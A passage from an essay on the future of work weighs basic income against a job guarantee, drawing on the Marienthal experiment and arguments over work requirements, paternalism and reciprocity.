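Some critics see a basic income as a way to placate people or forget about them. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Why Universal Basic Income Is a Bad Idea* (2019), compares it to the bread and circuses that Roman rulers used to keep the masses quiet. On this view, people need economic opportunities and political power, and a cheque would keep them from demanding either. The philosopher André Gorz argued similarly in *Critique of Economic Reason*, in the 1980s, that an income without work would let society forget the people it had excluded. He changed his mind in the 1990s and supported an unconditional income.

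In a recent poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of Americans said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Chan and colleagues conclude that a UBI would fall well short, because it replaces only the wage, does nothing about stigma, and may leave people dependent on whoever pays. They compare this dependence to that of a spouse who has no income and may be unable to leave an unhappy marriage.

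But their review leaves out basic income trials, and the German pilot suggests that money can do more than they acknowledge. Recipients reported more purpose and more control over their lives, which we wouldn't expect from people who felt bought off. Nearly all of them kept their jobs, though, so the pilot doesn't show whether cash would console someone whose working life was over.

Philip Pettit used the same example of a dependent spouse to argue for a basic income, because money of her own would help her leave. Whether citizens who rely on a basic income would be similarly trapped depends on how easily a government could take it away.

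The critics are right that the illustrator has lost something that money does not replace, but that would be a poor reason to refuse her the money. A payment is a pay-off only if the government treats it as the end of its duties to her, and a government that gives her a basic income can also offer her a job.

### A job for anyone who wants one

Under a job guarantee, the state offers work at a living wage to anyone able and willing to do it. The best evidence from a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, the Austrian municipality that includes the old settlement of Marienthal. From 2020, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person there. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, who evaluated the programme, describe the results in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026).

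Almost everyone who was offered a job took it. Compared with similar people elsewhere, participants gained structure, activity, company, shared purpose and recognition, which are almost exactly Jahoda's five benefits. Long-term unemployment in the town nearly disappeared, and Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the new jobs displaced existing ones. The jobs cost about €220 a month per participant after subtracting saved state benefits, taxes and the revenue from participants' work. Participants' incomes rose by €153 a month, so the remaining €67 or so was the net cost of the jobs' other benefits.

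This is a strong case, and the scheme cost less than one might expect. But it covered one small town, and the participants had been out of work for a long time. They were the people most likely to gain from a job and, if they would have been on benefits anyway, the cheapest to employ. Kasy (2025), who also worked on the German pilot, says the researchers took no payment for evaluating either scheme.

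A national scheme would have to find useful work for far more people, and for many more in a recession than in a boom. If the work is valuable, such as caring for the elderly, the government may be tempted to replace regular staff with guaranteed workers. If it isn't, participants will probably notice, and a pointless job is unlikely to give them much status or purpose. Managers would also have to decide whether to dismiss a participant who keeps turning up drunk, which would break the guarantee, or keep him, which would be unfair to his colleagues.

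Automation makes the first problem worse. If machines could do the work better, a guaranteed job would exist for the worker's sake. People might still like such a job. Gulf states long employed most of their citizens in undemanding public jobs, and Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier than private employees. But those jobs also paid unusually well, and citizens who had come to rely on them found it hard to adjust when oil prices fell in the 2010s.

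A job guarantee would also miss some of the people who most need support. People who are too ill to work could not take the jobs, and someone caring for a parent would have to give up that work to do a paid job instead. Kasy and Lehner therefore treat the two policies as complements. A basic income would provide a floor for everyone, and guaranteed jobs would go to people who need what work provides besides money.

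### From a benefit to a requirement

Suppose that work really is good for most people. Those who want a contribution test often go on to argue like this.

1. Paid work gives people structure, status and purpose as well as income.
2. People are better off with these things than without them.
3. So the state should withhold income from people who could work but decline to.

The benefits of work are a reason to offer it, perhaps even at considerable expense, but they don't by themselves justify withholding income from people who don't work. Similarly, the benefits of exercise give a government a reason to build swimming pools, but not to deny food to people who refuse to swim. An argument for withholding income needs a further premise, and there are two obvious candidates.

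The first is the paternalist view that people who turn down work are mistaken about their own good, and that the state may use the threat of poverty to correct them. Kasy and Lehner reject this on economic grounds. If people choose what is best for them, adding a work requirement to a benefit can only make them worse off, because anyone who would gain from a job could have taken it without the requirement. Paternalists deny that people always choose well, and they are right that a depressed man who has had fifty rejections may turn down a job that would help him.

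Yet nearly everyone in Marienthal said yes, so most of the people the argument is meant to rescue did not need a push. Compulsion may also undo some of the good it is meant to do, because people who chose their situation do better than people who were forced into it, whether that situation is a bad job or unemployment. Losing income also worsens the factor that best predicted distress among the unemployed Australians. A paternalist would have to show that the threat of losing support helps enough people into good jobs to outweigh the harm to those who still refuse or who fail to meet the conditions.

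The other possible premise is reciprocity, which is a serious one, but it makes the benefits of work to the worker irrelevant. If the surfer owes his neighbours some useful labour, he owes it even if the work would make him miserable. If he doesn't owe it, the possibility that he might enjoy the company is no reason to cut off his food.

A job guarantee would nevertheless strengthen the reciprocity objection, because it would meet John Rawls's condition that fruitful work be generally available. If the state offered everyone a decent, useful job, the surfer could no longer say there was no work for him. He would have to defend his income on other grounds, such as his share of the land or the claim that nobody should have to work for others in order to eat.
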